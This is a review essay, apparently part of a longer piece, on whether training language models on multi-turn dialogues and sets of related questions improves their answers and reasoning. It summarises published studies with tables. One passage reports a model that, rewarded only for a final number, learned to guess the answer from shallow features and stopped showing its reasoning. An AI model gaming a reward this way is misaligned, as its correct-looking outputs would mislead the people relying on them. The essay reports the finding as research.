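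Multiplying by quality, as Poly-EPO does, would give some protection against empty agreement. In the earlier example, committed answers have a quality of 1 and agree a quarter of the time, so their product is 0.25. Vague answers have a quality of 0.2 and never conflict, so their product is 0.2. The committed answers score higher, and their lead grows as they become better coordinated. But with ten questions, a model that chose evenly would almost never produce a coordinated set, so the vague answers would score higher from the start. A developer might therefore begin with small sets of questions and add more as the model's answers begin to agree.

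## Does training on multi-turn conversations improve a model's answers?

Training on dialogues could improve a model's answers in two ways. It could get the model used to answering after several earlier messages, a format effect that can occur whatever the labels reward. It could also teach the model to make its answers fit together, a coordination effect that requires labels that reward agreement among answers. The hypothesis that coordinated answers improve reasoning depends on the coordination effect, but most published evidence concerns the format effect. That evidence is fairly encouraging, partly because models have a clear weakness in conversations, and training can reduce it.

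### Models do worse when a task arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models normally receive in one message and split them across several. One problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the facts one message at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and has to correct this to five.

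The experiment covered 15 models, 600 tasks of six kinds (including code, database queries and arithmetic) and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the tasks came in pieces, scores fell by 39 per cent on average, even though the models often had several chances to answer and a conversation ended as soon as one answer was correct. To check that the splitting hadn't lost information, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list, and the models then kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks, including scores from two attempts to fix the problem by repeating information.

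| How the task arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second row and the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower in the last row, so the conversation before that message must be making its answers worse.

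The models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 per cent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause this loss of reliability in the two models they tested that way. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. The researchers found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much.

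Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less separately, so a new message doesn't overturn the previous answer. The ventilator and charity questions are also complete when the user asks them, so we can infer little from the 39 per cent drop about how well a model would answer them.

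### Have newer models fixed this?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models and the same six kinds of task. All five did worse when tasks came in pieces. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. The newer commercial models lost less than GPT-4o. Figures from the two studies are hard to compare directly, because GPT-4o's loss in the original results works out at about 28 points.

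The problem also appears outside these tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in models with and without document retrieval. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this drop is weaker evidence about format than a test that keeps the task the same.

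Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier answers cause the loss. They replayed conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. But they rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 points on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code contained useful work.

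In a second test, the researchers replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 64 per cent of them. That figure is somewhat inflated, because each conversation had several answers to replace and rerunning a model can change the result even without a replacement. On a smaller set of Qwen3-14B conversations, the researchers compared each edited replay with an unedited one and found an average gain of 8.5 points.

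Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute much more of the problem to earlier answers. They used GPT-4o to find the source of the error in failed conversations, and it traced 70 to 90 per cent of the errors to earlier answers. They also found that a model's last answer usually resembled the one before it, to about the same degree whether the last answer was right or wrong. They call this contextual inertia.

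The two findings are compatible, because deleting every earlier answer removes good work along with mistakes. But the deletion experiment is better evidence of cause, since GPT-4o could only read a failed conversation and judge where it went wrong. Either way, a model that sticks to its earlier answers already shows a kind of consistency within the dialogue, and that consistency is often harmful in these tasks.

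### TurnWise: the same question with and without a conversation

*TurnWise* includes a test of multi-turn ability and a method for producing training data. The test starts with questions from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn prompts. For each question, a language model writes related ones to go before it, forming a conversation of up to eight user turns. Every question makes sense by itself, so the model doesn't need the earlier turns to answer the last one. GPT-4 writes all the earlier answers, so every tested model sees the same history.

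The model answers the last question twice, once after the conversation and once without it, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better. A win rate below 50 per cent means the conversation made the model's answers worse. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B scored above 50, at 53.2. Conversations can therefore lower the quality of answers even when no information is missing, although the translation result might have suggested otherwise. A second version of the test compares the model's multi-turn answers with GPT-4's single-turn answers to measure their absolute quality.

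The training data follow the same recipe as the multi-turn part of the Olmo 3 mixture. Some conversations stack related questions or paraphrases in front of a real user's prompt, and others come from self-talk. GPT-4.1 wrote the stacked questions independently, which is inexpensive and keeps the conversation on topic. The preference pairs again rank a stronger model's last answer above a weaker model's.

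The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers. The next table shows the results. "Mixed" data combine stacked questions with self-talk. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Multi-turn answers against the model's own single-turn answers | Multi-turn answers against GPT-4 | Single-turn answers against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
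|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, plus 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT, plus 20,000 mixed conversations | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 stacked conversations | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, plus 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

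With DPO, adding 20,000 conversations raised the win rate against the model's own single-turn answers from 35.0 to 44.2. MMLU stayed at 68.0 and IFEval hardly changed. With SFT, the win rate rose more, but MMLU fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points, depending on the data, and IFEval also fell. The researchers suspect that imitation makes a model more sensitive to flaws in the example answers, whereas preference training depends mainly on the difference between two answers.

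This is a good reason for developers to include conversations in preference data. The unchanged MMLU score is at best neutral evidence for the hypothesis about reasoning. The training made the model better at handling conversations but not more knowledgeable, and the researchers didn't report any tests of mathematics or of reasoning about principles.

### More data, more turns or better coordination?

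The 20,000 conversations also gave the model more chat data, which might help even without the earlier turns. To test this, the researchers cut a set of 10,000 mixed conversations down to one turn each and trained on those instead. The last row of this table is a condition they did not include.

| Data added to the DPO mixture | What this step adds | Win rate against own single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|
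| None | – | 35.0 |
| 10,000 conversations cut to one turn | More chat data | 38.9 |
| The same conversations with up to eight turns | Dialogue format | 40.9 |
| The same conversations, with labels that reward agreement | Coordination | Not tested |

About two-thirds of the improvement, 3.9 points out of 5.9, appeared without any multi-turn data. The remaining two points could be due to chance, because each result comes from a single run. Conversations of up to four turns produced a higher win rate (42.9) than those of up to eight.

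The comparison with GPT-4 suggests a larger benefit from dialogue. The one-turn data raised the model's single-turn score from 42.8 to 50.1 but its multi-turn score only from 37.4 to 38.6, so the gap between them roughly doubled. With the full conversations, the gap stayed about the same. The conversation format seems to have a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the rise from 35.0 to 44.2 suggests. The 20,000-conversation result has no one-turn control of its own.

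None of this measures coordination. Suppose the last question asks for a principle for allocating scarce resources, and GPT-4 has already recommended drawing lots for the ventilator and funding each disease equally. The model under test might answer "treat competing claims equally" after this conversation and "save as many lives as possible" without it. The judge's instructions cover quality and relevance but don't include a preference for answers that fit the earlier ones. The training labels don't reward the fit either, because they depend only on which model wrote the answer.

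A model could even do well on this test by ignoring the conversation. If it always answered as if there were no history, it would win about half the time and beat nine of the ten models. That would be reasonable for self-contained questions, but in a dialogue about scarce resources the model could contradict itself without losing points.

The missing condition would be fairly simple to add. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same dialogues of related questions, one with preference pairs that reward agreement among answers and the other with pairs that reward something unrelated, such as clarity. Since both copies would train on the same amount of dialogue, any difference in how they answer new questions would come from what the labels rewarded.

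### Rewarding consistency with a persona

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded consistency directly. It trained language models to play human users, including a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. Models playing users often abandon their role. For example, a model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words, which makes it a poor substitute for a person when developers use it to train or test another model.

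The researchers defined three measures of consistency, each scored by a language model acting as judge. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the assigned persona. Q&A consistency checks whether questions about the persona get the same answers from the dialogue as from the original description. Line-to-line consistency checks whether each line agrees with everything the speaker said earlier, and comes closest to coordination. For lines *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>T</sub>*, it is

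$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\;\min_{i<t} J(r_i,r_t),$$

where *J* is 1 if the judge finds two lines consistent and 0 if it doesn't. A single conflict with any earlier line is enough to give a line zero. If a model's three answers are "lots", "most lives" and "treat competing claims equally", the second conflicts with the first and the third conflicts with the second, so *C* is 0. Replacing "most lives" with "equal funding" raises it to 1. But if the model withdrew its first answer for a good reason, a judge comparing the two lines might still return 0.

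Abdulhai and colleagues trained on prompt-to-line consistency, partly because line-to-line scores were already high in most settings. They report a reduction in inconsistency of more than 55 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-to-line score rose by 58.5 per cent in open-ended conversation, 20.6 per cent in the teaching task and 37.6 per cent in the therapy task. Reinforcement learning also did better than imitation and an offline preference method.

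The study reports only measures of consistency, including a human evaluation of ten dialogues, and not whether the trained models became better or worse at anything else, such as reasoning or factual accuracy. It is also closer to a test of following instructions than of coordination, because the prompt supplies the persona and the model only has to keep to it. In the scarcity example, the equivalent would be telling the model to favour equal treatment and then checking that it did.

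It does show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more consistent over a long dialogue when a judge can recognise consistency. The judge agreed with people on about 80 per cent of decisions, compared with about 73 per cent agreement between people. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of view. That matters less for a simulated patient, who shouldn't recover after one kind remark, than for an assistant, which should change its mind when a user points out a real mistake.

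### Does dialogue training help with single questions?

If training on multi-turn conversations improves reasoning in general, a model should also give better answers to questions with no conversation before them. Two studies tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and reached opposite conclusions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave the model up to five attempts at each mathematics problem. After a wrong answer, the user said only something like "try again". A version trained on single attempts gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70 per cent of its failures. Training with several attempts raised the success rate within five attempts by up to 14 per cent. It also raised the success rate on the first attempt, which is the more important result here.

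The improvement carried over to other subjects. On MMLU, success within five attempts rose from 66.8 to 85.2 per cent. This rise is hard to interpret because each question has four options, so a model could reach 100 per cent just by never repeating a wrong answer. Success on TheoremQA, a set of questions about mathematical theorems, rose from 32.0 to 40.8 per cent, which is harder to explain this way.

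In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used easier, grade-school problems and allowed up to eight attempts. A model trained on single attempts did about as well over eight turns as models trained on several attempts per problem, but the latter did worse when they had to answer without earlier turns.

The rewards may explain part of the disagreement. In two of the three versions that Liu, Song and colleagues tried, a correct answer earned full reward however many attempts it took, so training did little to favor getting it right the first time. In the third, later correct answers earned less, and single-turn performance fell by less. Liu, Wang and colleagues also reduced the reward with each attempt. But the studies also used different training algorithms and problems, so this explanation is only a guess. Both studies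 had the model retry the same problem, so neither trained it to keep its answers to different questions consistent.

Chen and colleagues took a different approach to tasks that arrive in pieces. They selected conversations in which a model failed to solve a problem that it could solve when given all the information at once. They then rewarded a correct last answer, with a bonus for answers that the original model would probably have given if it had received the complete problem in a single message. The training used only mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B's multi-turn accuracy rose from 44.3 to 65.4 per cent on mathematics and from 22.3 to 30.9 per cent on code. Its single-turn accuracy changed much less, falling from 78.2 to 75.4 per cent on mathematics and rising from 32.0 to 34.3 per cent on code.

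Training on mathematics helped with code, which is good evidence that a format effect can generalise. But the model mostly recovered ability it already showed with single messages. Chen and colleagues also tested DPO on final-turn comparisons, in which the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one was the model's own wrong answer to the same history. Averaged over three tests, one of four models improved slightly, one didn't change and two got worse, so training on dialogue doesn't always help, even when the labels are correct.

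*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) instead rewards models for waiting to answer until they have enough information. Chen and colleagues report that this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ratio of multi-turn to single-turn performance from 0.55 to 0.76, about as much as their own method did. Waiting wouldn't help with the ventilator question, because the user has already provided everything needed to answer it.

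Several of these methods improve answers by making the model rely less on its earlier ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues penalise repeated answers. Chen and colleagues use a bonus that depends on a prompt containing the user's messages but none of the model's earlier answers. This is safe in mathematics, where correct answers are always consistent with each other. On the scarcity questions, a model that learned to ignore its earlier answers could recommend drawing lots for the ventilator and then contradict that by giving "save as many lives as possible" as its principle. Training for coordination would have to teach the model to take its earlier answers into account and still recognise when one of them is wrong.

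## Does training on groups of related questions improve reasoning on new ones?

An answer key makes it easier to test whether linking answers to related questions improves reasoning, because researchers can check whether answers that agree are also correct. In published experiments, linking answers often helps with new questions of the same kind as in training. The benefit shrinks on other kinds of questions, and some models become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

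### The same questions with separate and joint rewards

TurnWise did not keep the conversations fixed and change only whether the labels rewarded agreement. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparison of this kind on questions about very large photographs. The model sees a shrunken copy of a photo and can zoom in on parts of it. In one photo, a woman holds up a small device as if taking a picture. A model can guess "smartphone" without looking closely, and ordinary training rewards that guess as much as an answer based on a careful look.

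The researchers edited the photo to make two more versions, one in which the device is a calculator and one in which it is a TV remote. All three versions have the same question but different correct answers. Together they form a contrast set, which a model solves by answering every version correctly. The model sees each version in a separate conversation. A model that ignores the device can solve the set at most one time in 27, and it reaches that rate only if it guesses evenly among the three correct answers.

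If *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability that the model answers version *v* correctly, the training objective for three versions is

$$p_1+p_2+p_3+\lambda\,p_1p_2p_3.$$

The first three terms reward each answer separately. The last rewards getting all three right, and λ sets its weight. In practice, training compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same version, then multiplies the resulting credit by 1 + λ*w*, where *w* estimates the chance that the model gets all the other versions right. Suppose a model identifies the smartphone and the calculator 90 per cent of the time and the remote 50 per cent. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.4 for answers about the remote and 1.2 for the other two, so training gives more weight to the remote, which the model gets wrong most often.

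The table shows the percentage of new contrast sets that a 9-billion-parameter model solved. There are 762 edited sets and 78 unedited sets, for which the researchers swapped real objects between shots. Setting λ to 0 removes the joint reward but leaves the data unchanged. At "low" resolution, the model sees each image at one megapixel or less.

| Training | Edited, low resolution | Edited, full resolution | Unedited, full resolution |
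|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Separate rewards (λ = 0) | 41.2 | 58.7 | 70.1 |
| Joint reward (λ = 0.5) | 46.9 | 63.3 | 77.4 |
| Joint reward (λ = 2) | 47.9 | 58.2 | 74.8 |
| Joint reward across unrelated questions | 42.1 | 57.3 | 71.4 |
| Separate rewards with GRPO | 50.2 | 59.3 | 75.6 |

Adding the joint reward with λ = 0.5 raised the score on edited photos by 4.6 to 7.4 points at the five resolutions tested. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers computed *w* from photos that belonged to other questions, so it depended on the questions being related. The joint reward helped the model read what was in the photo but not find the object, which its last zoom covered equally often with or without the reward. Low-resolution accuracy rose by 2.4 points on the original photos and by about 5 on the edited ones, where relying on common sense is more likely to give a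 wrong answer.

The GRPO scores in the last row of the table make the result less impressive. Like the λ = 0 method, GRPO scores each version separately, and the two differ only in how they scale the credit. GRPO beat the joint reward in six of the ten combinations of test and resolution, mostly the low-resolution ones, apparently because it taught the model to zoom more often. It also used about twice as many tokens. The choice of ordinary training algorithm can therefore matter as much as whether rewards are separate or joint. Giving the joint reward more weight didn't reliably help either, since the gain on edited photos at full resolution disappeared at λ = 2.

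Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They gave a model a passage containing a fact, along with copies in which they had changed the answer, so a model relying on memory would be right only about the original. With three versions per set, models trained with the joint reward solved 81.9 per cent of new sets and those trained with separate rewards solved 81.0 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. With eight versions the figures were 81.4 and 73.4, but with sixteen they were 78.9 and 77.9. The joint reward did better on average at every size, but three runs per method are too few to tell how much increasing the set size helps.

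The photograph experiments leave out the case in which joint labels should matter most. Every version has one correct answer, so a perfect model earns the maximum from either joint or separate rewards. The joint reward can change how quickly a model learns or which mistakes it fixes first, but the target is the same, so the experiments test only whether joint scoring is a better teaching method. For the ventilator and charity questions, the target is to follow one principle consistently, whichever it is, and separate scores can't express that.

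Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) made an earlier direct comparison in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*. They observed that training usually treats questions about the same passage as independent. They added a loss that compares the scores of question–answer pairs across a bundle of closely related questions, so the right answer to one question has to score well against the answers to the others. Accuracy rose by up to 9 percentage points on HotpotQA and ROPES, two reading-comprehension datasets. However, they trained and tested on the same datasets, so the gains don't show transfer to a different kind of question.

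### Contrast sets and edited training data

Contrast sets began as a way to test models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test questions, usually ones that changed the correct answer. In a film review, for example, an expert might replace "all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" with a statement that the film creates a deep connection. The experts edited examples from ten datasets, typically taking 17 to 50 hours per thousand.

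The models of the time did much worse on the edited examples. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it answered every question correctly in only 39 per cent of sets. People scored almost the same on the original and edited film reviews (94.3 and 93.9 per cent), so the edits had not simply made the examples harder.

A low score on whole sets can have two causes, which call for different training. The film-review model was right on 93.8 per cent of original reviews and 84.2 per cent of edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would get both right about 79 per cent of the time, close to the actual 77.8 per cent. Its score on sets was therefore low mainly because it had to be right twice. A grammar parser had to decide whether a phrase belonged with a noun or a verb, as in "demanded talks with local US commanders" and "demanded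 talks with great urgency". Its scores of 64.7 and 46.0 per cent would give about 30 per cent if the errors were independent, but it got both right only 17.3 per cent of the time because it tended to give the same answer after a sentence was edited. Better accuracy on individual questions would fix the first problem, while a joint reward targets the second more directly.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), had people rewrite film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. Classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the rewritten reviews, while classifiers trained on both did well on both. Later studies found that this benefit seldom extended to other kinds of data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tried the approach on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and found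 that models trained on the edited data generalised no better than models trained on ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) traced the problem to a lack of variety in the edits.

Edits that remove one shortcut can create another. Suppose people always reverse a review's verdict by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful". The rest of the review stays the same, so a model learns to look at that one word. It may also learn to ignore other useful evidence, such as the reviewer's remark that half the audience left early, because that remark now appears with both verdicts. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data partly for this reason.

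The same could happen with the invented records for the scarcity questions, where the preferred and rejected dialogues differ only in the charity answer. A model trained on thousands of them might learn only to check whether the charity answer matches the stated principle. It could still miss a contradiction between two reasons, or between a principle and a case it implies but doesn't mention. Varying which answer creates the conflict, and the kind of conflict, should reduce this risk.

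### Agreement between answering and checking

Other methods ask a model related questions and train it on its own answers when they agree. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true. They use the term generator–validator consistency for agreement between producing an answer and checking it. A model that approved everything would score perfectly on the simplest version of this test, so the researchers sometimes ask for a deliberately wrong answer, or randomly place the model's answer first or second of two options.

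Their training method has three steps:

1. Ask the model to produce an answer, then ask the same model in a separate prompt to check it.
2. Keep both responses if they agree, and discard them if they don't.
3. Fine-tune the model on the pairs that remain, then repeat with the improved model.

No step uses an answer key. The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on six tasks that included arithmetic, trivia and changing the style of a text. The next table gives unweighted averages across the six tasks.

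| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answering and checking | 65.1 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Score for answers produced | 63.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| Accuracy when checking | 79.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Accuracy improved, mostly in the first round. Fine-tuning on all the responses, including those that disagreed, left the answer score at about 64, so the filter was responsible for the improvement. The filter worked because answers that agreed were more likely to be correct. In arithmetic, 66 per cent of the model's raw answers were right, compared with 83 per cent of those that passed the filter.

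Later rounds kept raising agreement after answers had stopped improving. This was clearest on a task where the model changes one number in an equation to reach a new total. Between the first and third rounds, agreement on this task rose from 82.4 to 97.0 per cent, while accuracy in producing answers fell from 63.1 to 47.5 per cent. Once the model's responses to the two prompts nearly always agree, the filter removes little, and more of the remaining errors occur under both prompts.

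### Agreement between explanations and answers

A model may output that sparrows can fly because all birds can, but that penguins cannot. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained a model to avoid this. They used GPT-4 to generate follow-up questions that a question's explanation should answer. Claude 2 generated answers consistent with that explanation, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the results. They measured consistency by having another model use an explanation to predict the answers to related questions and check whether Llama 2's answers matched.

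This is close to asking a model for a principle and then checking whether the model applies it. The researchers tested the trained model on seven question-answering datasets, some on science, that it had not seen in training. Consistency rose on all seven, from an average of 76.1 per cent to 79.4. Average accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 68.8, but accuracy improved on only four datasets and fell on the other three.

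| Unseen dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 56.1 | 62.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 59.3 | 61.1 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| MS-Marco | 60.0 | 68.7 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Natural Questions | 60.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| MMLU, medical questions | 71.4 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| OBQA | 78.9 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.2 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 80.7 |

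The three losses came on the datasets where the model was already above 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between gains in consistency and gains in accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger models that wrote the training data. When Llama 2 generated its own data for one of the training datasets, consistency still rose by a relative 4.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 5.4 per cent.

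The method for generating the data could also teach mistakes. In the paper's example, the instruction to agree with the explanation "all birds can fly" produces the statement that penguins can fly. This makes the data consistent, but a better model would have withdrawn the explanation. The procedure doesn't check whether the explanation or the follow-up answer should be changed.

### Deductive closure training

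A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from it. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a fine-tuning method that starts with a statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that the first one implies or contradicts, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then finds the most probable logically consistent way to mark all the statements true or false, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

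Suppose the model gives "country music originated in the UK" a 60 per cent chance of being true. It gives an implication, "the UK is famous for country music", 30 per cent, and a contradiction, "country music originated in the US", 70 per cent. (The probabilities are invented.) If the first statement is true, the implication has to be true and the contradiction false. Multiplying the probabilities gives

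$$0.6\times0.3\times0.3=0.054.$$

If the first statement is false, the other two can take their likelier values:

$$0.4\times0.7\times0.7=0.196.$$

The method therefore marks the first statement false, although the model judged it more likely true than not when it considered it alone. Labels like these come from a whole group of statements, and no human judge supplies them. (Internal Coherence Maximization, a later method, also searches for labels that support one another.)

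Akyürek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of factual claims to mark true or false. The model got 71.7 per cent right with ordinary prompting and 83.5 per cent after the full procedure. Without the step that makes the labels logically consistent, it got 77.5 per cent. Both versions used the same number of generated statements, so the difference is fairly good evidence that choosing labels jointly helped. But when trained only on its own initial claims, with no implications or contradictions, the model got 80.0 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the full procedure.

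A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite answers, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland".

| Training | Called both claims true | Got both right | Accuracy on single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Initial claims only | 20.4 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| With contradictions | 12.0 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

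Adding contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 20.4 to 12.0 per cent, but the share it got right stayed at 47.6 per cent. The model had learned that two such claims are rarely both true, but it had not become better at telling which one was.

Deductive closure training produced larger gains when it was used to teach a model new facts and their consequences. Fine-tuning on a statement such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" usually doesn't teach a model to answer who Karen Lawrence's child is. Accuracy on such reversed questions was 2.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3 per cent after deductive closure training, though accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent. Another test used ten invented facts and questions that required combining them with other knowledge. Accuracy was 0.7 per cent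 after fine-tuning on the facts alone and 41.7 per cent after training on their consequences too. With a thousand invented facts, the best version of the method scored 15.4 per cent.

Much of this improvement comes from writing out the consequences and training on them, which may not make the model better at inferring new consequences. While generating training data, the model reversed 22 per cent of the statements about parents, so it was trained on some of the reversed facts. It also drew conclusions that don't follow. For example, when told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups played pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, it inferred that he was born there.

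In-context pretraining offers more indirect evidence. Pretraining normally fills the model's context with unrelated documents, but Shi, Min and colleagues' 2023 paper of that name introduced a method that places related ones next to each other. Models trained this way did better at reading comprehension and at learning from examples in the prompt. This supports the idea that models learn something from seeing related material together, but these models were still trained to predict text, with no reward for agreement between documents.

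### Rewarding the solution as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning on problems with a known answer usually checks only the final answer. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared this with a reward for the whole solution on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model gets a list of activities with start and end times and picks as many as possible that don't overlap. In the other, it looks for the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising values in their original order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that is 335, 452, 606, and the final answer is its length, 3.

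Each puzzle had only one best solution, and the test puzzles had different lengths from the training puzzles. An answer-only reward checked only the number, while a sequence reward required exactly the right items. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and took a majority vote over 256 attempts at each puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which the vote was correct.

| Puzzle | Reward | Right number | Right sequence |
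|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Number only | 68 | 34 |
| Scheduling | Exact sequence | 74 | 72 |
| Increasing subsequence | Number only | 58 | 8 |
| Increasing subsequence | Exact sequence | 63 | 42 |

With the answer-only reward, the model learned to estimate the length of the increasing subsequence without being able to find the subsequence itself. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave a number. Rewarding the subsequence raised the shares of both correct lengths and correct subsequences. Partial credit for a correct beginning raised the share of correct lengths further, to 70 per cent, with about the same share of correct subsequences.

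The researchers also tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as how often its values rise. These features explained almost none of the variation in answers before training and 74 per cent after training on the number alone. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model used heuristics, but the features explained even more, 78 per cent, after training on exact sequences, which made the model better at the task. The true length also depends on how often values rise, so the answers of a model that solved every puzzle would be fairly predictable too. The gap between 58 and 8 per cent is much stronger evidence that the model was guessing.

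When the model must also give the sequence, its number has to follow from that sequence, just as a record of three scarcity questions connects a principle to two decisions. The results also depend on which part is rewarded. The best method for scheduling starts by sorting activities by finishing time, so the researchers tried rewarding only the sort. Accuracy fell almost to zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. Adding the sorting reward to the other two rewards did no harm, but it didn't improve sorting on new puzzles. Rewarding only well-stated principles might likewise produce good statements without improving the decisions.

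### Adding related problems without a joint reward

Adding a well-chosen second kind of problem to training can improve transfer even when each answer is rewarded separately. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. The function turned one string of digits into another, and different inputs could give the same output. For example, if a function replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5, then 27, 22, 72 and 77 all become 22.

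Working backwards from the output, digit by digit, is a much better strategy than guessing complete inputs and testing them. A five-digit input has 100,000 possible values. A wrong guess rules out one of them, while working out the first digit rules out 90,000. The model learned to work backwards and reached about 90 per cent accuracy on functions it had not seen, but it went back to guessing on harder problems. It solved only 6 per cent of those in which the input and output had different lengths.

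Pang and Wang then changed half of the training problems so that each had only one possible input, such as adding 3 to every digit and dropping any tens. These problems were less like the hard test problems, which asked for several inputs, and they weren't clearly harder than the original training problems. Yet the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the hard problems and solved many more of them. Its accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed about the same.

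The extra problems gave the model more practice at the strategy the hard ones required. The reward never compared answers to different problems. This suggests that which related questions a dataset includes can matter a great deal, even if each answer is labeled separately. A gain from a new dataset of whole dialogues could therefore come from its questions instead of its labels.

### How far the gains carry

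How far the test questions are from the training questions explains much of the variation in these results. The nearest tests use new questions connected in the same way as those in training, such as new photographs with a swapped object. More distant tests use questions connected in a different way, and the most distant use questions from a new domain. The table sorts the main results by this distance and adds several transfer tests from the same papers.

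| Distance | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
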